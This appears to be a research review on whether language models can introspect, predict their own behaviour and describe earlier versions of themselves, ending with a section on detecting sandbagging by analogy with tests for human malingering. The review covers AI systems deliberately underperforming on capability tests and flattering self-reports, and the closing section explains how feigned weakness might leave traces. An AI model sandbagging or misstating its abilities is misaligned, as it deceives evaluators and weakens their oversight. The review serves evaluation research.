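Llama3-70B was no better at predicting which questions it would get right than an outsider that had learned from the same record of its answers. If models generally have no special access to themselves, a model's account of its earlier, weaker state deserves no more trust than an outsider's account. Some experiments do find that models predict themselves better than outsiders can, but researchers disagree about how large this advantage is and what explains it.

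### Two senses of introspection

Philosophers call people's special relation to their own mental states *privileged access*. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger. People know whether they are hungry without observing their own behaviour, while others have to infer it from that behaviour.

A model introspects in a thin sense if it can predict itself better than an equally informed outsider can. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, add that the outsider must be unable to do as well with the same or less computation. They describe a patient who wakes up, looks at a thermometer that someone used on her while she slept, and correctly reports a fever. The fever caused her report, but anyone else in the room could have made the same report by reading the thermometer.

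Much the same is true when language models report their *temperature*, a setting that controls how random their word choice is. Models that had just written a "crazy" sentence on request nearly always reported a high temperature, whatever the real setting. They were also no better at judging their own temperature than other models were at judging it.

In a stricter sense, a model introspects if an internal state causes the model to report that state, through a process inside the model. A model that notices its own strange output and concludes that something is wrong does not qualify, because it is inferring its state from its output. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) also requires the model to register the state in some way before reporting it. Suppose researchers stimulate a model so that it tends to produce the word "love", and it answers a question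 about its thoughts with "I am thinking about love". It may have started a natural sentence and ended it with the word it was being pushed towards, without first registering the state.

A model that simulates itself can introspect in the thin sense without introspecting in the thicker one. Suppose a friend asks a woman what the second letter of her answer would be if someone told her to name an animal. She thinks "elephant" and replies "L". She has predicted herself better than her friend could, but only by doing the task in her head, and she may have no idea why she thought of an elephant. A model can likewise work out its usual answer and then give the second letter. A different model can't predict the first one this way, because its own weights might produce "tiger".

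### Predicting one's own answers

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known test of the thin sense. They described a prompt to a model and asked about a property of the answer it would give, such as the answer's second character. They fine-tuned Llama 70B on about 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on the same examples of Llama's behaviour. Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's 31.8% of the time.

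GPT-4o was the stronger model, so this also tests whether a model can predict a weaker one. The result seems to conflict with the correctness models' result, but those models only had to predict whether an answer would be right, which depends largely on how hard the question is. The second character depends on the exact answer, and 30,000 examples may not be enough for another model to learn what Llama would write.

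The advantage disappeared on more complex tasks. When predicting some properties of their longer answers, models did no better than always guessing the most common behaviour. They were no better than other models at predicting whether a hint or a follow-up question would sway them. The training also did not clearly improve results on a broader test of what models know about themselves. Binder and colleagues note that self-simulation would explain the failure on long answers, since a model can work out a short answer internally before it writes anything, but probably not a long one.

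*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) offers another explanation for Llama's advantage. A model predicts similar models well, and it is more similar to itself than to any other model. GPT-4o may have done worse only because it is unlike Llama. A fairer comparison would use a model nearly identical to Llama, such as the same model trained again from a different random starting point.

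They made this comparison with 21 models, none of them fine-tuned for the task, on pairs of sentences of which only one is grammatical. They measured each model's preference in two ways:

direct preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

prompted preference = log P("1") − log P("2")

The direct preference uses the probability the model assigns to each sentence as text. The prompted preference uses the probability that it answers "1" or "2" when asked which sentence is better. If models had special access to their own knowledge of grammar, a model's prompted preferences should match its own direct preferences better than they match those of a very similar model. Song and colleagues found no such advantage once they accounted for similarity between models, and a second experiment on predicting the next word gave the same result. Even within a single model, the two measures agreed only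 weakly, with κ around 0.25.

However, a near-twin is a very demanding comparison. Suppose a model's prompted preferences draw on its direct preferences, but with enough random error that the two correlate at 0.40. If a twin's direct preferences correlate with the model's at 0.95, the prompted preferences should correlate with the twin's at about 0.38. The experiment would have to detect a difference of 0.02, so its result is better evidence against a large self-advantage than against a small one. The prompts also asked about English rather than about the model, so the model could answer correctly without using its own probabilities.

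### Injected concepts

To test the thicker sense, researchers have to change an internal state and see whether the model's report changes with it. Lindsey did this with *concept injection*. Lindsey recorded the internal activity of Claude models when they received the prompt "Tell me about" followed by a word, then subtracted their average activity for other words, which left a list of numbers representing the word's meaning inside the model. Lindsey then told the model that researchers might inject a thought, added these numbers to its activity and asked whether it noticed one.

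The model succeeded only if it reported a thought before naming it and then named the right one. If it had named the concept first, it could have inferred the injection from its own words. Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model, succeeded about 20% of the time at the best layer and injection strength. It reported no thoughts in 100 trials without an injection. The injections did not make it more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions, so they were not just pushing it towards agreement.

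In most trials the model failed to detect the injected concept, though the concept sometimes appeared in its answer anyway. After Lindsey injected "ocean", a model replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

Later experiments suggest that models detect less than these successes imply. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the test with 821 concepts in two large models with public weights. At the best layer, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 53.9% of its coherent answers, but it named the right concept at most 13.9% of the time at any layer. Of its wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect something unusual without identifying it, and then make up the content. Some of the reports may reflect only a readiness to say yes, since with one of the more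 effective settings Qwen also claimed in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands.

Models may also detect injections that they don't report. When the two models denied noticing an injection, their middle layers often favoured "yes" over "no" 10 to 1,000 times more strongly than without one, but later layers suppressed this signal. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports a similar signal in a smaller Qwen model, even though the injection was limited to the first turn of the conversation.

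Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added trials in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept but the researchers injected nothing. Four models with public weights often mistook this for an injection, even when told to distinguish the two. Their reports therefore seem to reflect that something is unusual, not specifically that someone has altered their internal activity. Singh and colleagues argue that even perfect detection would not prove introspection, because a simple program could print "my activations were altered" whenever a number passed a threshold, without monitoring itself in any interesting sense.

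Concept injection is still the best evidence that models have special access to themselves in the stronger sense, because researchers control the internal state and the model's report depends on it. But being able to notice that something is odd would not help a model describe what it used to know.

### Explanations that help outsiders

Three studies from 2026 tested newer models on more realistic tasks, and they disagree. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether a model's explanation of one decision helps others to predict its next one. For example, a model reads a patient's profile, says whether the patient has heart disease and explains why. A second model, the predictor, then reads the profile of a similar patient and guesses what the first model will say, once with the explanation and once without it. The benefit of the explanation is the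 share of the predictor's errors that it removes:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises the predictor's accuracy from 70% to 80%, the gain is 33%. Across 18 models, the gain was between 11% and 37%.

Any sensible explanation might help, so Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The model's own explanation produced the larger gain in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, even when the other model was stronger. Because the predictors were wrong roughly 30% of the time without an explanation, this advantage amounts to only about one more correct prediction in a hundred. The similarity objection also applies, because the researchers excluded explanations from closely related models, which might have been just as good.

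Some explanations were also badly wrong. In one dilemma, staying on course would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. GPT-5.2 stayed on course and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved. Between 5% and 15% of explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer.

### Forecasts with no advantage

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) found no self-advantage. The researchers searched for unexpected behaviour in real conversations and edited the prompts to find its causes. For example, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the range of numbers that a short program would produce in 26 of 30 attempts. After the researchers renamed the program's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made this mistake in only 1 of 30.

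They turned such findings into yes-or-no questions about whether a particular edit would change a model's behaviour. They then trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on 23,944 questions about their own behaviour, and trained separate copies on the same number of questions about the other model. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. Claude Opus 4.8 did at least about as well without this training, by reading the conversation.

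Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models to predict how often they would behave in certain ways. One of their nine tests measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, separately for each academic subject. The model predicts these rates, and its score is the correlation between the predicted and actual rates. The researchers also asked the same questions about "capable AI agents in general":

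| What the model sees | Correlation when asked about itself | Correlation when asked about AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 |

Seeing the exact questions helped, but asking the model about itself did not. The difference between 0.24 and 0.28 is within the margin of error. A model's record of its past behaviour was no more useful to the model itself than to other models. When a model used its own record, its predictions correlated with its behaviour at 0.19, while Claude Sonnet 4 reached 0.28 with the same record.

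The average of other models' predictions about themselves also matched a model's behaviour better than its own predictions did, with a correlation of 0.35. This comparison is a little unfair, because averaging cancels out errors, as it did with GPT-5's ratings of exam questions. A fairer comparison uses one model's predictions at a time. These correlated at 0.27 with the model's own behaviour and at 0.25 with that of other models, so almost nothing in them was specific to the model that made them.

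One possible reason is that models all behave alike, which would leave nothing specific to know. Blandfort and Pawar estimate how much of a model's behaviour is its own with the formula

1 − (r / c)²

Here r is the correlation between the model's rates and the average rates of other models, and c is the highest correlation that noise in the measurements allows. If r is 0.6 and c is 0.9, the model-specific share is 0.56. The share was only about 0.04 for performance across subjects, but about 0.97 for some tests of models acting as agents. The models still failed to predict the model-specific part of their results on those agent tests.

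Asking a model about itself consistently made its answers more flattering. When given only a description of the situation, models estimated that they would do something harmful 15 percentage points less often than AI agents in general would.

### Why the results differ

Self-simulation could explain much of the disagreement, because the tasks differ in how easily a model could simulate its own answer. Binder and colleagues' models could predict some of their short answers but not their long, free-form ones. The decisions in Mayne and colleagues' study were a single yes or no, while Karvonen and colleagues asked how an edit would affect a long, free-form response. The rates in Blandfort and Pawar's study are even harder to predict this way, since a model would have to simulate many conversations to estimate a single rate. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model cannot read such a rate from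 its own computation because the rate is not represented anywhere in the computation of a single answer.

The studies also differ in which outsider they compare with the model. Those that found an advantage used an outsider from another family, while Song and colleagues used close relatives and found none. But the choice of outsider can't fully explain the results, because Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B also come from different families and predicted each other as accurately as they predicted themselves.

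An earlier study by Belinda Li and others does not fit this account. According to Karvonen and colleagues, it found a self-advantage with the same two models when the task was to predict whether removing a hint would change an answer. Binder and colleagues had found no such advantage for hints with GPT-4o and Llama 70B. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) cites the Li study as evidence that models need much less training data to learn to explain themselves than to explain another model. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be fragile. It may also take more data to appear on varied tasks, because a model first has to learn how the target usually behaves.

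The most useful next experiment would repeat the tests that found an advantage, but use a near-twin of the model as the outsider. If the twin did as well as the model, the advantage would come from similarity rather than special access. Until then, the evidence supports a small self-advantage on short, simple answers and gives little reason to expect one for general descriptions of behaviour.

### Knowing what one can do

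A model that misjudges its own ability has a poor starting point for describing a weaker model. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 programming tasks before attempting it. Every model was overconfident, but most were better than chance at telling which tasks they would solve. In Tullis and Feder's terms, they had some resolution but poor calibration. Newer and larger models generally had no better resolution, except among Claude models.

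Experience of failure helped only some models. In a second experiment, models could accept or decline a series of tasks, earning a dollar for each success and losing one for each failure. The researchers chose the tasks so that a model could solve about half. Claude Sonnet 3.5 soon learned to accept only about half, although it still overestimated its chances of success. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and made almost no profit. On longer programming tasks, the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked.

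Those models are now well behind the frontier. In the first two experiments, the researchers also turned reasoning off so that models could not solve a task before estimating their chances of success. A correct estimate is not evidence of special access, since an outsider can also see that a task looks hard.

Models contain more information about their chances of solving a problem than their estimates suggest. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on models' internal activity after the models read a problem but before they began to answer. On maths problems, a probe of GPT-OSS-20B distinguished future successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.78 when the model reasoned briefly, compared with 0.68 for a simple predictor based on the words in the problem. With more reasoning, the model solved more problems but the probe's AUROC fell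 to 0.64, perhaps because success then depends more on how the reasoning goes.

However, the model may be unable to report what a probe finds, like a patient whose blood test reveals an illness she can't feel.

The probes also showed that models represent human difficulty more clearly than their own. On about 4,000 problems from a school maths competition, probes recovered the difficulty for human students with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87, compared with 0.40 to 0.64 for the models' own success rates. Much of the information about human difficulty is in the wording, since the word-based predictor reached 0.72 to 0.74. Still, the probes' correlations for human difficulty are far higher than the average of 0.28 for the ratings that models gave when Li and colleagues asked them how hard exam questions were. The comparison is rough because the exams were different and the probes had training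 examples, but it suggests that models rate difficulty badly partly because they don't use what they have learned about it.

### From accounts of oneself to accounts of weaker models

Blandfort and Pawar think that models describe themselves with a general theory of AI assistants, learned from text about such assistants. If so, a model should describe a weaker assistant about as accurately as it describes itself. Their results fit this, since the frontier models' predictions about themselves matched the behaviour of smaller models about as well as they matched the frontier models' own behaviour.

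A general theory should also produce much the same account whichever weaker model the prompt names. In the July 2026 experiment on imitating weaker models, the stronger models rarely changed their answers when the name changed. The account should be most accurate about weaknesses that most models share, such as difficulty with certain subjects, and least accurate where models differ, as they do when acting as agents. It might be more accurate for older models that people have written about at length, because a model can learn about those from its training text.

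Self-simulation would not solve this problem, even if models are good at it. A model can run only its current weights, and a weaker model's answers come from different ones. If it predicted those answers by working out what it would say itself, its predictions would lean towards what it knows, just as Fischhoff's students leaned towards the outcome they had read when they guessed the answers of people who had not read it.

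## Describing the model it used to be

A model's own past might seem an easier target than a different weaker model, because the present model developed from it. But a question such as "What did you use to say about this?" could refer to the same model before further training, to the previous version that the company sold under the same name, or to the same model a few sentences earlier. Each of these leaves different traces:

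| Past state | What the present model still has |
|---|---|
| Its weights before further training | Much of what they contained, mixed with the later changes |
| The previous version with the same name | Text by and about it in the training data, and some of its weights if the developer built the new version from them |
| Its own processing earlier in the conversation | The text so far, and the internal activity from reading and writing it |

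### After further training

Some of what a model could do before fine-tuning survives even when its behaviour changes. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes 40 fine-tuning runs on harmless data, 22 of which made the model less likely to refuse harmful requests. Probes trained on the original models' activity could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones when applied unchanged to the fine-tuned models. But at the last position before the answer, the signal had faded more in models that had become more compliant. Like other probe results, this does not show that the model itself could report how it used to respond.

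In *Looking Inward*, Binder and colleagues tested how a model's self-predictions change when its behaviour does. They took a model already trained to predict its own answers and fine-tuned it on 1,000 answers by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no examples of predictions. The model's predictions shifted with its behaviour, matching its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. When the researchers used more of Claude's answers, the model lost the ability to predict itself.

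The model could have matched some of its old answers by chance, or because they were the obvious ones, so the 21.7% is not evidence that it remembered them. To detect memory, an experimenter would also need to know how often a model that had never given those answers would match them.

Blandfort and Pawar instead trained four models on records of their own behaviour. They asked yes-or-no questions about behaviour and attitudes, worded so that affirming a behaviour meant answering yes in some and no in others, and measured how much more often a model affirmed the behaviour with the first wording. If a model affirms a behaviour 80% of the time with the first wording and 55% with the second, the gap is 0.25. In training, they showed the model a few questions of one kind and asked it to estimate how many out of 100 such questions it would answer with yes, using its own measured rate as the correct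 answer.

The training improved the models' predictions for 40 categories of question that it had not covered, but it also changed the behaviour they were predicting. Blandfort and Pawar therefore measured the behaviour again. The first three columns show correlations between predicted and actual gaps, and the last shows how far the gap moved on average:

| | Before training | After training, with new behaviour | After training, with old behaviour | Change in the gap |
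|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.27 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.17 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.04 |

Blandfort and Pawar say that Llama, whose behaviour changed most, partly describes the model it "used to be". Their correlations suggest this more clearly for Qwen, whose predictions fit its old behaviour better than its new one, while Llama's predictions fit its new behaviour better. Correlations ignore the overall level of the rates, so Llama could still have predicted rates that were right for its old self, but we can't tell from these figures.

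Some of the apparent gain in self-knowledge arose because training made Gemma more typical and therefore easier to predict. On a separate test of discrimination in decisions, the correlation for Gemma's self-reports rose by 0.41 after training, but predictions based only on other models' average behaviour also improved by 0.12.

The two experiments don't conflict, because Binder and colleagues trained only the answers, while Blandfort and Pawar trained the predictions. Blandfort and Pawar used the old behaviour as the target for those predictions, and the behaviour itself shifted as a side effect.

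A model that predicts a short answer by simulating itself uses its current weights, so the prediction changes when they do. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that its rate of a behavior across many questions is instead a fact the model learns, which can go out of date. They found some support for this when they trained Llama on 30,000 examples, using Binder and colleagues' kind of training. Its accuracy at predicting single answers rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, while the average correlation for its self-reported rates rose only from 0.18 to 0.19.

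In both experiments, any match with the old behaviour is accidental. Someone who gives an old phone number by mistake thinks it is current, so she is not remembering the past. To recall its earlier behaviour deliberately, a model would have to describe both its present and its earlier behaviour and distinguish between them.

No published experiment appears to have directly tested whether a model can describe how it used to behave. An experimenter could save a checkpoint, change the model's behaviour by fine-tuning, and then ask the model how it answers now and how it answered before. The saved checkpoint would supply the correct answers to the second question. A useful control would be a second model that behaved differently before fine-tuning but behaves the same way after it. If both models gave the same account of their past, the account would not depend on what that past was.

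### Describing what changed

A model that can't recall its earlier behaviour might still be able to describe what training changed. Jan Betley and others reported in 2025 that fine-tuned models could describe habits that their training examples showed but never stated. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*. They trained one model to prefer risky bets and another to write insecure code, changing only a small part of each. The risky-bet model described its habit correctly in 100% of its answers, and the insecure-code model did so in 85%.

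Most of the questions were about the present, such as "Do you write secure or insecure code?" One included the statement that researchers had fine-tuned the model to choose between lotteries in a particular way, and the model had to say which way. But a model can answer this from its present preference too, and the answer "risk" doesn't show how cautious it used to be.

Bozoukov and colleagues also produced the same reports without fine-tuning, by adding one fixed list of numbers to the original model's internal activity. A constant push towards risk could change both a model's choices and its description of itself, without the model comparing itself with an earlier state.

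In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained an *adapter*, a small set of additional weights, to make a fine-tuned model describe how it has changed. They created 4,760 altered versions of a model, each of which brought up a particular topic, such as basketball, only when a message began with a secret code. They trained the adapter on 4,660 of these versions and tested it on the other 100. With the adapter, Qwen3-4B scored 4.76 out of 5 for naming its topic, compared with 1.21 when asked without it.

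A second adapter scored 4.22 at naming the news event in a set of invented stories the model had trained on. Neither adapter could do the other's task, and an adapter trained to find the secret codes identified none of the 100.

Knowing what a model learned helps a lot in describing what facts it had before. If fine-tuning taught a model about an invented boat race in Vancouver, the earlier model had no information about the race. Knowing what was learned helps less in describing earlier behaviour. A report that the model now brings up basketball doesn't show what its responses used to contain instead. Goel and colleagues note that their adapter has no access to the original model, so it can't get this information from there.

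A broader test shows that models are far from being able to list what they have learned. In *Imprint Reader*, Chen, Lin and Shao (2026) trained a copy of Qwen3-14B to describe changes in weights, using 8,592 facts and 8,592 behaviours. They kept only facts that the model could not answer questions about before the change but could afterwards. They also included empty and random changes to teach the copy to report nothing when nothing had been learned. On new changes, at least one of 100 attempted descriptions was correct for 2% of the facts and 16% of the behaviours.

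Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, had more success with behaviours. With their adapter, an automated investigator identified the hidden behaviour in 59% of its attempts on a benchmark of 56 models, compared with 53% for the next-best method. But the adapter can also report behaviours that the starting model already had, which a true before-and-after comparison would leave out. In a separate test, the team used two behaviours, one of which was flattering researchers at a particular company. The models described the behaviour in 22% and 26% of their answers when fine-tuning had added it after the adapter's training, and in 8% and 10% when the starting model already had it.

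The work closest to such a comparison is by Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*. They collected 213 models that other people had fine-tuned, often for purposes unrelated to safety. They then put 1,523 test prompts to the fine-tuned and original models, and a language model rated each response from 1 to 5 for harmful compliance. For each of 13 categories, such as violence, they calculated

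shift = average score after fine-tuning − average score before

If the original model averages 1.4 and the fine-tuned one 2.1, the shift is 0.7 and the model has become riskier. The researchers trained adapters to report these shifts, and the adapters also worked to some extent on models and categories they weren't trained on.

The researchers' own adapter receives two separate signals at each layer, the output of the original weights and the amount that fine-tuning adds to it. The signals can be separated because fine-tuning added new weights and left the original ones in place. This adapter generally did better than a standard one, which can't separate the two signals. The judgment of whether a model had become safer or riskier depended mainly on the output of the original weights in the later layers.

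However, that output is not the original model's activity, because the signal reaching each later layer already includes changes from earlier layers. An adapter might also learn during training how safe the original model was, and then would only have to judge how safe the model is now. Even a correct report of the shift would not reveal any particular answer the earlier model gave.

### The previous version with the same name

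Someone who talks to Claude for many months may be talking to several models in turn, such as Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7. If the developer trained the new version from scratch, it has none of its predecessor's weights, and its only information about its predecessor comes from text.

A model might describe its predecessor more accurately than itself, because its developer collects the training text after people have reviewed, quoted and studied the older model but before anyone has written about the finished new one.

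Models' mistakes about their own names fit this argument. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) lists cases in which GPT-4 called itself GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. Similarly, gpt-oss-120b gave a knowledge cutoff that matched GPT-3.5's. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), four reasoning models named the right family in 314 of 320 trials, but none gave its exact model name.

*Say Shibboleth* (2026) tested 15 models working as agents. The agents answered 16,925 software prompts for a model name, and 7,854 of the answers (46%) named a different model. Six of the ten most common false names belonged to models no longer in service, but those ten names made up only 14% of the false answers. The agents may have entered any name they expected the software to accept, so a false name is weak evidence of what a model would say about itself in conversation.

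A model sometimes identifies itself correctly when the service's label is wrong. *Forty Questions* (2026) identifies models by their one-word answers to a fixed set of questions. One service sold as Llama 4 Maverick gave the answers of Google's Gemma 4, and its written reasoning mentioned an instruction saying that Google had trained it. A developer's own service used an older model's name but gave answers consistent with a newer release. A researcher comparing a model with its predecessor therefore has to check which model is answering.

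Knowing an older model's name is also much easier than knowing how it behaves. Published text often includes a model's release date, test scores and well-known mistakes, but rarely its answers to thousands of questions. The new model's training data may include a lot of text that its predecessor wrote, but if that text is unlabeled, the new model can't easily tell which version wrote it. It may therefore rely on a general theory of AI assistants, as Blandfort and Pawar think models do when they describe themselves. No published experiment appears to have compared how well a model predicts its predecessor with how well it predicts itself.

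One proposal is for developers to supply the missing labels by tagging each old version's outputs with the version number and including them in the new model's training data. A user could then ask how version 4.6 would have handled a question, and the tag would prompt version 4.7 to answer as 4.6 would have. In a more elaborate variant, developers would store an adapter for each old version.

The result would still be version 4.7's impression of version 4.6, and it could sound more authoritative than it is. The proposal therefore adds a second step, in which the system retrieves a record of how the older model reasoned in the conversation the user is asking about. The new model would use this record to explain what had changed, and the user could check the explanation against the old conversation.

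Nobody appears to have tested the proposal. It could partly work, since model names helped Xiao and colleagues' predictor and past games helped the chess simulators. But in both cases the system learned about its target from records, as any outsider could. If the developer still has the old weights, running them is more reliable than asking a new model to imitate the old one.

### Earlier in the same conversation

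Within a conversation, a model's earlier and current states share the same weights. The model computes internal activity at each word it reads or writes, and it can draw on that activity directly when processing later words. It can therefore use more than the text when someone asks about what it said a moment ago.

Lindsey tested whether Claude models do this. The model read a sentence and had to say what word came to mind, but Lindsey replaced its answer with a random word, such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually replied that it was an accident. It could have worked this out by rereading the sentence and judging that "bread" was an unlikely answer, or by consulting its activity from before the answer, which would show what it had been about to say.

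To separate these possibilities, Lindsey injected the concept of bread into the model's activity while it read the sentence, before the word "bread" appeared. The model then claimed more often that it had meant to say the word, and it sometimes invented a reason. The effect was weaker when Lindsey injected an unrelated word, or injected the concept of bread after the answer, while the model was reading the question about whether it had meant it. The difference in timing suggests that the model's report depends on its activity from before the answer. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, but many of the other models also showed it to some degree.

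The injection might also have changed how the model understood the sentence. If the sentence now seemed to be about bread, the model could have reread it and concluded that "bread" was a natural answer. Lindsey checked whether the model could still copy out the sentence, to make sure the injection had not overwritten the text. But a model can copy a sentence correctly even if its associations with that sentence have changed. Lindsey also stresses that these abilities are unreliable and that the mechanism behind them may be shallow.

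Still, this is the best evidence that a model can draw on one of its own past states when reporting on it. The earlier activity could also help reduce hindsight bias. These models process text from left to right, so later text can't change the activity at an earlier word. Suppose a model reads about the war between the British and the Gurkas, estimates the chance of a British victory and then learns who won. Unlike Fischhoff's students, it has a record of its state before it learned the outcome, in the activity at those earlier words.

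A model would still have to rely on that earlier activity and ignore the outcome, which is now also in its prompt. No published experiment appears to have tested whether models can do this when asked what they thought before they learned something.

This record also depends on the same model continuing the conversation. If a newer version takes over, it uses its own weights to compute new activity for the old messages. Like the word "bread" in Lindsey's experiment, the older version's answers then appear in the conversation as the newer version's own, although the newer version did not write them.

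## Telling feigned weakness from real weakness

If models misjudge what weaker systems get wrong, they may also be bad at pretending to be weaker, which could help evaluators detect sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) warn that if a model sandbags on tests of dangerous capabilities, its developer may release it with too few safeguards. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes research showing that models can deliberately lower their scores.

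A low score can also have innocent causes:

- honest failure, when the model lacks the ability
- refusal, when the model openly declines to answer
- poor prompting, when the model has the ability but the wording or format of the test does not bring it out

An evaluator can usually recognise a refusal from the answer itself, but honest failure and poor prompting are harder to tell from sandbagging because they can produce the same wrong answers. *Propensities Please* (2026) points out that sandbagging is relative to a model's real ability, which may be unknown. In its experiments, a wrong answer counted as sandbagging only if the same model had answered correctly under ordinary conditions and an AI judge, after reading the model's reasoning, concluded that the mistake was deliberate. This standard can't detect sandbagging in a model that hides its ability every time.

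### Why imitation might leave a trace

The argument that evaluators can detect feigned weakness has three premises:

1. To pass as a weaker system, a model has to know what that system would get wrong.
2. Models are inaccurate about this at the level of individual questions.
3. Inaccurate imitation produces a pattern of answers that honest weak systems do not produce.

If all three are true, feigned weakness should leave a statistical trace.

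If an evaluator checks only the total score, a model can feign weakness without knowing what a weaker system gets wrong, because random errors can produce the same score. An AI agent's successive total scores may still help to detect this, and *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (2025) proposes a statistical test that uses them to distinguish sandbagging from incompetence.

The second premise fits models given only a short instruction, such as those that rarely changed their answers when the prompt named a different weaker model. But training on examples of the target's past behavior can make an imitation much more accurate, as it did for the chess simulators. The premise therefore describes how models usually perform now, not a permanent limit.

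The objection to the third premise is that honest systems can have odd item profiles too. A model trained on unusual data may fail easy questions and solve hard ones. An evaluator therefore has to know how much the profiles of honest systems vary before treating an odd one as evidence of sandbagging.

### People who feign impairment

Clinical psychologists have a similar problem with *malingering*, which is faking or exaggerating symptoms for a reward such as compensation. Malingerers often misjudge how real patients respond. In *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders*, Orthey, Vrij and colleagues (2019) asked students to feign red-green blindness on a test where they repeatedly had to pick the green square from a red and green pair. They analysed 73 students who had tried to mix right and wrong answers at random.

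For 36 of these students, the squares ranged from vivid to faint. Vividness should not affect the accuracy of someone who can't tell the two colours apart, but the two were significantly linked in 27.8% of the students, compared with 5% of simulated guessers. Of the students who showed the link, 60% did better on vivid squares and 40% did worse, so they did not agree on what a colour-blind person would find hard.

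The colour task is a *forced-choice test*, in which the person must choose an answer even if they say they don't know it. Someone who really can't answer two-option questions has to guess, and will be right about half the time. Someone who scores far below half probably knows many of the answers and is avoiding them.

On a test with 50 such questions, a guesser gets 25 right on average, with a standard deviation of about 3.5. If X is the number of right answers, the probability of 15 or fewer is

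P(X ≤ 15) = [C(50, 0) + C(50, 1) + … + C(50, 15)] / 2⁵⁰ ≈ 0.003

Here C(50, k) is the number of ways to get exactly k questions right. Of 1,000 people guessing, about three would score this low. A score of 20 is much weaker evidence, because about 10% of guessers score 20 or lower.

The forced-choice test needs no data from real patients, but it misses many people who feign. According to Orthey and colleagues, it catches 40% to 60% of them in laboratory studies and clears about 95% of genuine cases. Pearson's *Use of the VIP Test in Forensic Assessment*, a chapter from a test publisher's manual, describes scores significantly below chance as very compelling evidence of malingering, but notes that few malingerers score that low.

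The *performance-curve* method looks for errors on easy items. A real patient's accuracy falls as the questions get harder, whereas someone who is feigning may miss easy and hard questions about equally often. Isler (1997), in *Detection of Malingering on Raven's Standard Progressive Matrices*, applied this method to a test with five sets of 12 visual puzzles, A to E, that become progressively harder. The formula, which Gudjonsson and Shackleton had used in 1986, is

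rate of decay = (2A + B) − (D + 2E)

where each letter stands for the number of puzzles solved in that set. Suppose a patient and a person who is feigning each solve 33 of the 60 puzzles:

| | A | B | C | D | E | Rate of decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real patient | 11 | 9 | 7 | 5 | 1 | 24 |
| Feigning | 7 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 3 |

The evaluator has to compare people with similar totals, because someone who solves nearly every puzzle also has a low rate of decay. Isler's healthy volunteers, who were doing their best, had the lowest average rate. Isler therefore set a separate cut-off for each range of totals, at half the average rate for honest people in that range. For totals around 35, the average rate was 22 and the cut-off was 11, but only four honest people had totals in that range.

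Isler tested 60 people who were feigning brain damage and 90 who were not, including 60 with real brain injuries. The table compares the results with those of Gudjonsson and Shackleton, who tested soldiers, and those of Frederick and Foster, who used a two-option puzzle test:

| | Feigners caught | Honest people wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Performance curve, Gudjonsson and Shackleton | 82.8% | 4.9% |
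| Performance curve, Frederick and Foster | 26.3% | 0% |
| Performance curve, Isler | 31.7% | 11.1% |
| Very unusual wrong answers, Isler | 56.7% | 7.8% |
| Score no better than guessing, Isler | 10.0% | 0% |

The performance curve worked much better in some studies than in others. In Isler's study, counting the wrong answers that fewer than 5% of honest people gave worked better than the curve. This count could catch someone who missed questions an honest person might miss but gave implausible answers to them. Isler chose the cut-offs using many of the same honest people, so the false-alarm rates might be higher in a new group.

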